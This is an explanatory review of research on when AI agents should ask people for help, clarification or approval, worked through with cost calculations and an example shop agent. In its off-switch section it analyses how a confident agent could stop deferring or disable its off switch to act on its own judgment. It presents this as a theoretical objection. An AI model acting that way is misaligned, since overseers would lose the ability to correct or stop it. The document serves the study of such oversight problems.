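Confidence also doesn't explain some differences in how often people look for information. In *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing*, Mohr, Ince and Benwell (2024) had 908 people judge which of two boxes contained more dots. After a first answer, participants could give up 5 or 20 points for a second look. A correct final answer earned 100 points, so the second look was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by more than 5 or 20 percentage points, respectively.

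People paid for a second look more often when they were unsure and when the price was low, as they should. People with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were less confident than others despite being equally accurate, but they didn't pay for more second looks. Mohr and colleagues suggest that they may have expected the extra look not to help, or may have lacked the motivation to use it. People with compulsive tendencies were overconfident but didn't pay for fewer looks, although Boldt and colleagues had found that such people set fewer reminders relative to their needs. Older people looked again more often, even after the researchers allowed for their lower initial accuracy, and ended up as accurate as younger people.

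Unlike taking a second look at some dots, asking another person risks revealing ignorance. *When Less Is More*, by Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, cites a survey of 122 villagers in India, of whom 88% felt they could ask others in their community for advice only so many times. In 64% of the cases where they felt limited, they said they had held back to avoid appearing weak or uninformed.

Chandrasekhar, Golub and Yang (2018), in *Signaling, Shame, and Silence in Social Learning*, tested this reluctance in an experiment. When needing information was a sign of low ability, people of low ability were 55% less likely to ask for it. Chandrasekhar and colleagues distinguish signalling, where people avoid asking because the question would reveal low ability, from shame, where they feel inhibited even when the other person already knows their ability. Signalling mattered more overall, but shame was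 especially strong between people who were socially close.

Such reluctance can be expensive. *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, by Saouma, Stanton and colleagues, reports a field experiment at a sales firm where some workers had structured meetings to seek advice from a randomly chosen colleague. Their sales rose by more than 15% on average, and the effect lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. The gains came from making it easier to seek advice, which suggests that the obstacle lay with the people who needed it. Jason Sandvik, one of the researchers, told Freeman Magazine that employees may fear looking incompetent or may not know whom to ask. The meetings dealt with both problems, though only the fear is a form of embarrassment.

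It is harder to show that embarrassment stops people from asking for help when nobody is watching. Chen and Son (2024), in *High Impostors Are More Hesitant to Ask for Help*, gave 144 students four difficult puzzles and a button that showed how to solve them. Over a third never pressed the button on the mathematical puzzles, and those students failed to solve them. Despite the title, students who felt like impostors weren't significantly less likely to ask. The students worked alone at a computer, so some may have wanted to solve the puzzles themselves.

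*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) argues that people can hand work to an AI with less social risk than to a colleague, because they have no relationship with the AI to protect. These studies show that silence isn't proof of overconfidence. They don't suggest that an AI agent feels embarrassed when it asks a person, but it may stay silent for other reasons, such as instructions that discourage questions.

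### How a question differs from a reminder

People could rely on their reminders, so they mainly had to judge their own ability. An agent deciding whether to ask a person for help must also judge how likely that person is to be right. In Xu and colleagues' study, unaided people correctly answered only 28.4% of the questions about which GPT-5-mini was least confident, while the model correctly answered 37.7%, so handing them all to people would have made the results worse. Questions that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. As with Hu and colleagues' paid hints, whether to ask depends on how much the help would add.

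A person's accuracy also varies with their attention. When Fügener and colleagues repeated the free-choice condition in February 2021, accuracy was 53.4%, down from about 74% in the earlier studies. They attribute the drop to online workers being more careless during the pandemic. In another study at about that time, people working alone scored 48% on blurred images and the AI scored 54%. The AI could still gain 9 points by delegating, but the best ask threshold was 0.50, compared with the 0.717 used in the first study. An agent designed for an attentive expert would have handed over too many images.

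The way an agent asks for help can make a person less useful as a check. Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers to questions where it had low confidence. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model's own answer was correct, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, which could have been chance. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct. Unlike a reminder, which returns what its user put into it, a person who sees an agent's guess may just repeat that guess.

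Someone who sets an unnecessary reminder spends their own effort or loses their own points, but an agent that asks an unnecessary question takes up someone else's time. The benefit of an aid can still be weighed against what it uses up, as long as that includes the other person's time. The idea that people offload to spare themselves mental effort doesn't apply to agents as easily, because an agent that asks saves its own effort while the user has to make the effort of answering.

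Fügener and colleagues' 87% doesn't reflect the burden of interruptions or the delay of waiting for a reply, because the people whose answers improved the AI's result had already classified all 100 images. Unlike a reminder, which is available as soon as someone has set it, a manager may be asleep when the agent's question arrives. None of the experiments described here measured the effects of such a delay. Being asked isn't always a burden, though. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments on people working with AI, reports that Hemmer and colleagues found people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated tasks to them, whether or not they knew it was doing so.

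The biggest difference is in what the other person knows. Whether a photograph shows a poodle doesn't depend on who looks at it, so a better image classifier needs less help. But the manager's answer about "old" stays valuable however skilled the shop's agent becomes, because the manager decides what the task is. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes a similar point about subjective tasks such as designing a compelling logo, which typically need a person to specify what they value and give repeated feedback.

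The experiments on reminders and delegation didn't test for such gaps in intent. Participants knew what the task was, so the training that helped people judge their memory might not help anyone notice an ambiguous instruction. The experiments have even less bearing on permission, because a participant who set a needless reminder or kept the wrong image was always allowed to do so.

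## When is a question worth its cost?

Asking a question takes some of a person's time, and usually some of the agent's, but it makes the agent more likely to get the task right. Whether it is worth asking depends on how likely the agent is to succeed without help, how much an answer would improve its chances, and how much is at stake.

### The ask threshold

Suppose the shop's agent is about to take a step that will either succeed or fail. Success is worth V points and failure costs L points. If the agent acts at once, it succeeds with probability p. If it asks first, it succeeds with probability q, but the question costs c points. The expected results are:

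acting at once = pV − (1 − p)L = p(V + L) − L

asking first = qV − (1 − q)L − c = q(V + L) − L − c

Asking is better when the second figure is larger. The L cancels, and dividing by V + L gives the ask threshold:

ask when p < q − c / (V + L)

The stakes, V + L, are the difference in value between success and failure. Suppose the stakes are 20 points, a question costs 2 points, and the agent's chance of success after asking, q, is 0.95. The threshold is then 0.95 − 2/20, or 0.85. An agent that is 85% likely to succeed without asking has nothing to gain or lose on average by asking, because the answer would raise its chance of success by 10 percentage points, which is worth the same 2 points that the question costs.

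The same rule applies to the paid hints in Hu and colleagues' memory experiment, where 40 points were at stake and a hint cost 3. If a question is free, the threshold is q. Fügener and colleagues, for example, set their image classifier's threshold at people's average accuracy.

The formula uses the same q for every step, although steps that are hard for the agent are often hard for people too. The cost c has to include the time the person takes to reply, any time the agent spends waiting and, as Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) point out in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, the delay to other agents that need the same person.

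### How misjudged confidence leads to both errors

An agent doesn't know p, so it has to compare its own estimate with the threshold. Suppose an agent has a 75% chance of success but believes it has 90%. At stakes of 20 points, it acts, because 0.90 is above the threshold of 0.85. Asking would have raised its chance of success by 20 percentage points, worth 4 points, at a cost of 2, so this under-deference loses 2 points on average. Another agent has a 92% chance of success but believes it has 80%, so it asks. The answer adds 3 percentage points, worth 0.6 points, at a cost of 2, so this over-deference loses 1.4 points on average.

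An agent can misjudge its chance of success without harm if its estimate and the true chance fall on the same side of the threshold for asking. For example, if the threshold is above 80%, an agent that has a 60% chance of success but believes it has 80% still asks, as it should.

Raising the stakes to 200 points moves the threshold to 0.95 − 2/200, or 0.94, and changes which mistakes matter.

| True chance | Believed chance | Stakes | Threshold | The agent | Better choice | Points lost |
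|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 20 | 0.85 | acts | ask | 2 |
| 92% | 80% | 20 | 0.85 | asks | act | 1.4 |
| 75% | 90% | 200 | 0.94 | asks | ask | 0 |
| 92% | 80% | 200 | 0.94 | asks | ask | 0 |
| 90% | 96% | 200 | 0.94 | acts | ask | 8 |

At the higher stakes, the first two agents are both right to ask. Asking would still gain the underconfident agent only 3 percentage points, but that gain is now worth 6 points. The last agent overrates itself by just 6 percentage points, yet it loses more than either of the others did at the lower stakes.

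A needless question loses at most c, as long as the answer doesn't make success less likely, while failing to ask can lose nearly the whole stakes. An agent that doubts its own estimate should therefore lean towards asking when the stakes are high. But needless questions add up over a long task. An agent that takes 100 small steps with a 92% chance of success on each, and asks about them all, wastes 140 points and a good part of someone's day. If the stakes are below about 2.1 points, the threshold falls below zero, so even an agent that is sure to fail shouldn't give up 2 points to ask.

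We can use the same formula to measure the value of good calibration and discrimination. Each of the three agents described earlier wrote 100 scripts, of which 25 were faulty. Suppose that each script has stakes of 20 points. Agent A gives every script 75%, so it asks about all 100 and gains 2 points on each, or 200 in total, compared with never asking. Agent B gives 60 scripts 95% and the other 40 scripts 45%. It asks only about the 40 and gains 8 points on each, for a total of 320. Both agents are perfectly calibrated, so the extra 120 points come from B's better discrimination. Agent C gives its faulty scripts 99%, so it never asks and gains nothing. If its designers learned from past results that 99% means failure, it would ask about only the 25 faulty scripts and gain 425.

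### Asking, acting or leaving things alone

This calculation assumes that the agent eventually acts, but often it could also do nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) works out when a program should act, ask, or do nothing. Its example is LookOut, an assistant that Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft built for the Outlook email and calendar program. When a user opened a message, LookOut used a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment.

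Horvitz assigned a value to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants, and had the program pick the option with the highest expected value. Suppose that a wanted appointment is worth 10 points, an unwanted one −10, and a question −2, and that p is the probability that the user wants the appointment. Opening the appointment without asking is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. Asking is worth 10p − 2, because the program opens the appointment only if the user says yes. Doing nothing is worth 0. The program should therefore do nothing when p is below 0.2, ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act without asking when p is above 0.8.

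Both thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted window is more of a nuisance when the user is concentrating on something else. If the penalty for it is 20 points instead of 10, the program should be 90% sure before it acts without asking. Failing to help is worse when the user is in a hurry. If the penalty for a missed appointment is 10 points, the program should start asking at 10% instead of 20%. LookOut let users enter these values themselves or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz notes that setting a threshold directly still involves an implicit judgment about values. For example, choosing 0.85 for the ask threshold described above, when q is 0.95, implies that the penalty for a question is a tenth of the stakes.

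LookOut could also do part of the job. When it couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. The shop's agent could likewise list the 18,000 customers without deleting them. A partial step like this is useful if the agent has understood the manager, and it is easy to discard if not.

### What it is worth to know what someone means

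LookOut had to decide whether a user wanted one particular thing. When an instruction has several possible meanings, the agent also has to choose which question to ask. Decision theorists have had a measure for this since the 1960s, called the value of information. It is the expected value of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the value of the best action now:

value of a question = sum over the possible answers of (probability of the answer × value of the best action given that answer) − value of the best action now

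Suppose the shop's agent thinks there is a 60% chance that "old" means customers who have stopped ordering, a 30% chance that it means closed accounts, and a 10% chance that it means rows left over from the previous software. Deleting the right records earns 10 points and deleting the wrong ones loses 10. If the agent acts now, its best choice is to delete the customers who have stopped ordering, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points.

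| Question | Chance of deleting the right records afterwards | Value of the question | Value after a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which of these three do you mean?" | 100% | 8 | 6 |
| "Do you mean closed accounts?" | 90% | 6 | 4 |
| "Do you mean the rows from the previous software?" | 70% | 2 | 0 |

The last question helps little because the manager will probably say no. In the 10% of cases where the answer is yes, the agent knows what to delete. In the other 90%, it still chooses to delete the lapsed customers, which is right in 60% of all cases. Asking raises its chance of success only from 60% to 70%, so the question is worth no more than it costs.

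An answer can tell the agent a lot about the person and still be worth nothing if it doesn't help the agent decide what to do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal a preference but wouldn't help the agent choose, whereas asking about an arrival deadline could settle it. In the shop, if the lapsed customers and the customers with closed accounts were the same people, the agent wouldn't need to know which group the manager meant.

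Two recent methods apply this idea to agents built on language models. The first, *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026), looks for ambiguity in the details a tool needs rather than in the wording of the request. If a user says "call Alex from work" and has two contacts named Alex, an agent that looks only at the name may ask which one, but the question is unnecessary if only one of them has a work number. If the user wants to text Maya, who has a home number and a work number, the request sounds clear but leaves two possibilities. The method treats these as equally likely, so asking would raise the chance of using the right number from 50% to 100%, which gives the question a score of 0.5.

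This separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about what the model will produce. But the score measures only how much a question raises the probability of making the right tool call, and doesn't account for the stakes. A question about which of two songs to play scores the same as one about which of two accounts to pay. The method's cost term is also narrow, because it penalises a question only if the agent has already asked about the same detail. A separate rule stops the questions when the best remaining one would raise the agent's certainty by less than a tenth of its current level.

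Suri and colleagues tested the method with OpenAI's GPT-4o and a simulated user. On ambiguous requests, the agent made 59.7% of the tool calls correctly and asked an average of 1.39 questions per task, compared with 55.7% and 2.56 questions for the best competing method. When requests already contained everything the agent needed, it still asked an average of 1.08 questions. That was about half as many as the competing method, but ideally it would have asked none.

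*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes the stakes into account when deciding whether to ask. The agent lists the possible answers to its task and asks a language model how likely each one is. It then considers several yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. For each question, it has the model predict the reply if each possible answer were correct, then re-estimates the probabilities of the answers given each reply. It asks the question with the highest value after subtracting costs, and stops asking when no question is worth its cost.

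They compared this with an agent that asks until its confidence reaches a fixed level, using two guessing games. Identifying an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing a patient was worth 10, with 0.05 points deducted for each question. In one example, the agent with a fixed level of 90% asked 17 questions to identify an alpaca, while the value-of-information agent gave the same correct answer after 8, at 55% confidence. For one patient, the fixed-level agent reached 90% after 9 questions and gave a wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information agent asked 13 and got it right.

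The method did well overall, although it depended on the model's estimates. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 points per question, it scored 14.14 across the two games, against 11.49 for the best fixed confidence level. An agent that always asked the maximum number of questions scored 14.40, since the penalty was so small. Dong and colleagues tested a wider range of penalties with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their method beat the alternatives at the three lowest but lost at the two highest. At 0.20 points per question it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent with accurate probabilities that asks only worthwhile questions should on average do no worse than one that never asks, so this one probably overestimated how much the answers would help. The two models were also less well calibrated on the diagnoses than on the animals.

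Stakes can change the value of a question even if every probability stays the same. Suppose that deleting any customers when the manager meant only the leftover rows would lose the shop 100 points instead of 10. Deleting the lapsed customers is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −7 points, so the agent's best choice without an answer is to do nothing. The question about the previous software is now worth 4 points instead of 2, because a "no" makes it safe to go ahead. Its score by Suri and colleagues' measure would be the same as before.

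None of these methods can put a value on a meaning the agent hasn't thought of. If the agent lists only one reading of a request, they give every question about the user's meaning a value of zero. This may be why some agents in Zhao and colleagues' tests went ahead after seeing one matching record, unaware that there was a second. Dong and colleagues gave their agent a complete list of animals and diseases, the value of a correct answer, and the penalty for asking a question. The shop's agent would have to estimate all of these.

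A question's value also depends on how the agent uses the answer. The standard calculation assumes the agent will make the best possible decision, but a real agent may ignore or misread the reply. Huang and colleagues measure a question's value by running the same agent several times from the same point in a task, with the same hidden user goal. In some runs the agent asks the question first, and in others it continues as usual, which may include asking its own questions. The question's value for that agent is the difference in average results. This value can be negative even if asking takes no time or effort, and it can change as the agent gets better at using answers or working without them.

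### What approval is worth

When an agent asks for approval, it has already chosen an action, and the person allows or stops it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) analyse this choice as a game between a robot and a human. They wanted to know whether a machine could have a reason to let people switch it off, even though being off would prevent it from achieving its goal. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, do nothing, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow or stop it.

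Let U be the value of the action to the human, which is positive if the action is good for them and negative if it is bad. If the robot acts at once, it can expect E[U], the average of U over everything the robot thinks possible. If it does nothing, it gets 0. A perfect judge would allow the action only when U is positive, so waiting gives the robot U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones. The gain from deferring is therefore:

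gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the manager would want the 18,000 customers deleted, in which case deleting them gains 10 points, and a 20% chance that the deletion would be a mistake and lose 30 points. Acting at once is worth 8 − 6, or 2 points on average. Asking first is worth 8, because the manager would stop a bad deletion, so asking gains 6 points. If the agent wrongly believes that the deletion is 98% likely to be good, it values acting at 9.2 points and asking at 9.8, a gain of only 0.6. If a request uses up 1 point, the agent will act without asking and lose an average of 5 points compared with asking.

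| Agent's belief that the deletion is good | Acting at once | Best choice alone | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10 | do nothing | 5 |
| 70% | −2 | do nothing | 7 |
| 75% | 0 | either | 7.5 |
| 80% | 2 | act | 6 |
| 90% | 6 | act | 3 |
| 98% | 9.2 | act | 0.6 |
| 100% | 10 | act | 0 |

The gain from asking is largest at 75% confidence, where acting and doing nothing have equal expected value. At lower confidence, the agent would do nothing without an answer, so asking gives it a chance to carry out a useful deletion. At higher confidence, it would act without an answer, so asking protects against a harmful deletion. Here the gain is the chance of harm multiplied by its size, L, so the agent should ask when its confidence is below 1 − c/L, or about 97% when L is 30 and c is 1.

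If the agent could instead ask a clarifying question whose answer always led it to the right action, the threshold would be 1 − c/(V + L), or 97.5%. This is higher because such an answer both prevents the failure and produces a success, while a refusal only prevents the failure. An agent that gets a refusal may therefore still need to ask what the manager wanted.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an agent never loses by deferring to a human who judges perfectly, and strictly gains if it thinks its action could be either good or bad. The proof requires that deferring carry no penalty, since with any penalty a sufficiently confident agent will stop asking. It also requires that the human's decision depend on whether the action is good. If the human switched the agent off at random, the agent would learn nothing from it and would have no reason to allow it. A human who makes mistakes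 reduces the gain and can make deferring worse than acting alone, as when a toddler alone in a self-driving car can reach the off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any beliefs the agent might have and any pattern of human error.

In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot did the most good when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More doubt than that made the robot more willing to defer, but past a certain point it also made the robot less useful. The extra doubt did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from, because it first had to pick a sensible one to propose. The researchers also conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct.

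### Agents that think they have nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the agent defers only because it learns something from the human's decision. The main objection to relying on this is the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this objection as a response by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research organisation, to the Berkeley group of Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors.

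The argument is that an agent can learn what people want without submitting to their decisions. The shop's agent could read the manager's emails and study which records the manager has deleted before. If this raised its confidence from 80% to 98%, the gain from asking would fall from 6 points to 0.6. Once the agent thought it could learn nothing new from the manager's answer, it would see no gain from asking and no reason to wait for permission. Its uncertainty would therefore make it defer only temporarily. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge part of this. In their game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. They note that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

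One reply is that a good assistant should behave this way. If the agent has learned enough about the manager to be right 98% of the time, a request that loses 1 point to prevent an average loss of 0.6 wastes the manager's time. An agent that knew what the manager wanted would do no harm by acting without asking.

But an agent that wrongly believes it is right 98% of the time will make the same calculation as one that really is. The objection is most serious when the possibilities the agent considers don't include the truth. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates this with an AI that plans to serve human preferences by filling the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It isn't quite sure which colour that is, so it might well ask, but no answer about colours would stop it making paperclips. Similarly, the shop's agent might consider only different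 definitions of an old customer, and never the possibility that the accountants need the invoices. Studying more of the manager's emails could make it surer of the definition without making the deletion any safer.

Another reply is that a person may know things the agent doesn't, even if the agent knows exactly what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves note that a robot could lack some key fact and choose a course that the human knows would be disastrous. For example, the manager may have heard this morning that an auditor is coming. This gives the agent a lasting reason to ask, because new facts keep appearing. But the agent will act on this reason only if it allows for facts it hasn't seen, and an agent that is wrongly certain about the manager's wishes may be wrongly certain about the facts too.

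The theorem and the objection both also assume an idealised agent that keeps explicit probabilities for what people want and always picks the action with the highest expected value. Developers don't generally build language models that way, so a current agent may ask for approval out of trained habit when acting alone has the higher expected value, or act alone when asking does. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a current agent will defer, and the objection doesn't show that it will stop deferring once it is confident.

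The disagreement is about whether an agent's high confidence can be trusted. If it can, deferring less as the agent learns is harmless and saves people's time. Otherwise, the requests that the agent skips will include some of those where a refusal would have mattered most. The shop could have the database software block every large deletion until the manager approves it, so that the manager would be asked even when the agent believed it was 98% likely to be right. The manager would then have to answer some requests that weren't worth 1 point.

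## When in a task should an agent ask, and who gets answered first?

An agent can use the ask threshold to decide whether a question is worth asking now. But during a long task, it could ask later, or look for the answer itself and ask only if it can't find it. When one person oversees several agents, answering one agent's question keeps the others waiting.

### How quickly an answer loses its value

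An agent that guesses builds its later steps on the guess. If the manager explains what "old" means before the shop's agent writes its deletion script, the agent can write the right one. If the manager explains later, the agent has to start again, and once it has deleted the records, the explanation may be useless.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly answers lose value. They used 84 task descriptions that each lacked something the agent needed: the goal (what to produce), an input (where to find the data), a constraint or context. The agents couldn't ask for the missing information. The researchers supplied it in a message from the user after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps that the same model took on average with full instructions. They also ran each task with full instructions, and with the information missing throughout.

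The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with DeepSeek V3.2 added for one set of tasks. Newer models now outperform all four. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of code repairs.

| Tasks | What was missing | Full instructions | Answer at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | No answer |
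|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| MCP-Atlas | Input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| MCP-Atlas | Constraint | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| MCP-Atlas | Context | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
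| SWE-Bench Pro | Constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Context | 67% | 92% | 92% | 67% | 92% | 92% | 75% |

On MCP-Atlas, an early answer about the goal was almost as good as full instructions, but an answer 30% of the way through the task had lost most of its value. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for spreadsheets, and the agents assumed JSON when the user meant CSV. When the answer came at 10%, they produced the right file from the start. When it came halfway through, two of the three models had to throw away three to five steps, and by 90% all three had finished the task in the wrong format.

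Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about the goal are valuable only in the first 10% of a task, while answers about inputs stay valuable until about halfway through. They suggest that agents can partly make up for a missing input by exploring. For example, an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customers can list the tables and try them until it finds the right one.

The results support this contrast only weakly. On MCP-Atlas, an answer about inputs raised success by 13 percentage points when it came 10% of the way through the task, but by only 3 points at 30% or 50%. That is a loss of about three-quarters of its value between 10% and 30%, as with answers about the goal. On SWE-Bench Pro, an answer about the goal still raised success from 46% to 71% when it came 90% of the way through. Answers about constraints also lost value gradually on SWE-Bench Pro, but on MCP-Atlas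 the agents did no better with full instructions than without them, so these answers had no value to lose. The results for answers about context come from too few tasks to show a pattern.

Timing made little difference in a third set of tasks, simulated office work from TheAgentCompany. These tasks were so hard that the agents succeeded at most 29% of the time even with full instructions.

Gulati and colleagues' detailed results mostly contradict their claim that agents do worse with an answer after the halfway point than with no answer. Across the three sets of tasks, there were 11 combinations of task set and type of missing information. In only one of these, missing inputs on MCP-Atlas, were results clearly worse with an answer 90% of the way through a task than with none. Asking early is better, but a late answer is often still worth having. Delay also wastes work. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents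 took an average of 0.7 unnecessary steps before an answer at 10%, and 10.4 before an answer at 90%.

In a separate test on the office tasks, the agents could ask a simulated user for the missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. That is late for a question about the goal, but the delay may not have mattered much, because timing made little difference on these tasks.

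### Searching before asking

Asking everything at the start would avoid wasted work, but the agent could have answered some of the questions itself. Wang and colleagues modeled this choice mathematically. In their model, each agent has a task that lacks one fact. In each short period, the agent can either search the records for the fact or do a piece of work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send a question to a person, who is free in each period with probability a and answers at most one question per period. The question stays open until the person answers it or the agent finds the fact and withdraws the question.

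Each period of delay adds a penalty of w points, and w is higher for urgent tasks. A search adds c, sending a question adds κ for the interruption, and an answer adds η for the person's time. The best plan has the lowest expected total penalty.

Suppose the shop's agent needs to know how many years without an order make a customer "old", and the manager may have settled this in an earlier email. Let p be the probability that the fact is in the records at all. (In the ask threshold, p meant the agent's chance of success.) Let α be the probability that one search finds the fact if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is:

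q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

The numerator is the probability that the fact is in the records, that k searches miss it, and that the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that the first k searches fail, either because the fact isn't there or because they missed it. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance that the next search finds the fact falls from 0.30 to about 0.21 after one failure and 0.14 after two.

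| Failed searches so far | Chance that the fact is in the records | Chance that the next search finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.300 |
| 1 | 43% | 0.214 |
| 2 | 27% | 0.136 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.079 |
| 4 | 9% | 0.043 |
| 5 | 4% | 0.022 |

The agent doesn't get any worse at searching. Each failure just makes it less likely that there is anything to find.

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with no other work left needs to track only its number of failed searches. It should search until that number reaches one threshold, then ask. While it waits for the person, it should keep searching until the number reaches a second threshold. After the agent has asked, another search is worthwhile if:

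q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

If a search succeeds, the person doesn't have to answer, which saves η, and the agent avoids an average wait of 1/a periods. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for an answer, 1 point for each period of delay, and 0.1 points for a search, and the person is free half the time (a = 0.5). Finding the fact then saves 1 + 1/0.5, or 3 points. With the chances in the table, a fifth search saves about 0.13 points on average, but a sixth saves only about 0.07, which is less than its 0.1-point penalty. The agent should therefore stop searching after five failures.

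A successful search before asking also avoids the interruption. In the same example, the agent should ask at once if the penalty for interrupting is 1.5 points or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. When the penalty is small, the agent should therefore ask immediately and keep searching while it waits. When the penalty is very large, it should search for longer before asking than it would after asking, when the interruption has already happened.

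This is more flexible than a fixed rule such as Zhao and colleagues', which puts read-only checks before questions. Similarly, *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) instructs a model not to ask about data it could retrieve with tools. Such rules make sense when the agent knows a quick query will return the answer. When a search is slow and may find nothing, asking first can be better.

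### Working while the question waits

Wang and colleagues show that having other work to do can give an agent more reason to ask early. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the fact is in the records, and a single search would settle whether it is. The person is again free half the time. The agent loses 1 point each for delay, interruptions and answers, and 0.1 for a search. It can search first and ask only if the search fails, or ask at once and search only if the person is busy.

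| Other work left | Expected cost of searching first | Expected cost of asking at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work should search first, but one with a period of work left should ask at once, because the person can answer while it works. If it searches first and finds the fact, it still has to spend another period on the work. If it asks at once, the work delays it only when the person is busy and the search succeeds. The saving here is small, and the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

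The advantage depends on the agent being able to withdraw its question. If the software made the agent stop searching once it asked, asking at once would cost 4 points, and the agent should search first. In further calculations with repeated searches, being able to withdraw lowered the cost in every case. It also increased the number of questions the person answered in 19% to 40% of cases, depending on how reliable the searches were and how much other work there was. Agents asked more because they had less to lose by asking early.

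Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses a person's attention. They recommend that software let agents keep working and searching after they ask a question, and withdraw it if they no longer need the answer. The shop's agent could ask what "old" means and, while it waits, check whether any two customers share an address row, which would be useful to know whatever the manager answered.

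### Several agents and one person

People who use agents heavily often run several at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. During one week in June 2026, 28.6% of the OpenAI workers who used Codex ran five or more agents at once at some point. This was much less common outside OpenAI, where about two-thirds of users never ran two at once.

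In August 2026, agents in interactive sessions at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The study found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for people accounts for 80% of the delays in Claude sessions. An idle agent isn't necessarily a problem, though, and *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the Anthropic study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

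When several questions are waiting, the obvious solution is to score each one, perhaps by its urgency, and have the person answer the highest first. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on each task alone always gives the best order. Suppose the manager has three agents:

- The checkout agent is fixing the shop's payment page. Each period of delay costs 4 points, and there is a 75% chance that the records contain its answer.
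- The report agent is preparing sales figures. Delay costs 1 point, and there is a 10% chance that the records contain its answer.
- The banner agent is designing an advertisement. Delay costs 0.5 points, and only the manager knows the answer.

The manager can answer one question each period, one search shows whether the records contain an answer, and searches and questions cost very little. The table shows the lowest expected cost after each choice of whom to answer first.

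| Agents with questions | Answer checkout first | Answer report first | Answer banner first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout and report | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| Checkout, report and banner | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only the checkout and report agents, the manager should answer the checkout agent first, because delay does more harm there. Once the banner agent also needs an answer, starting with the checkout agent would probably leave the other two waiting. The manager should instead answer the report agent while the checkout agent searches, since the checkout agent will probably find its own answer and leave the manager free to answer the banner agent. The scores of the checkout and report questions would therefore have to swap when the banner agent arrived, even though neither task had changed.

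But such reversals are rare. In 3,942 random groups of three tasks, adding the third task changed which of the other two should come first in 2.0% of cases and changed the best decision in 0.8%. So a simple score may work well in practice, even though it can't always be right.

### Putting a price on shared attention

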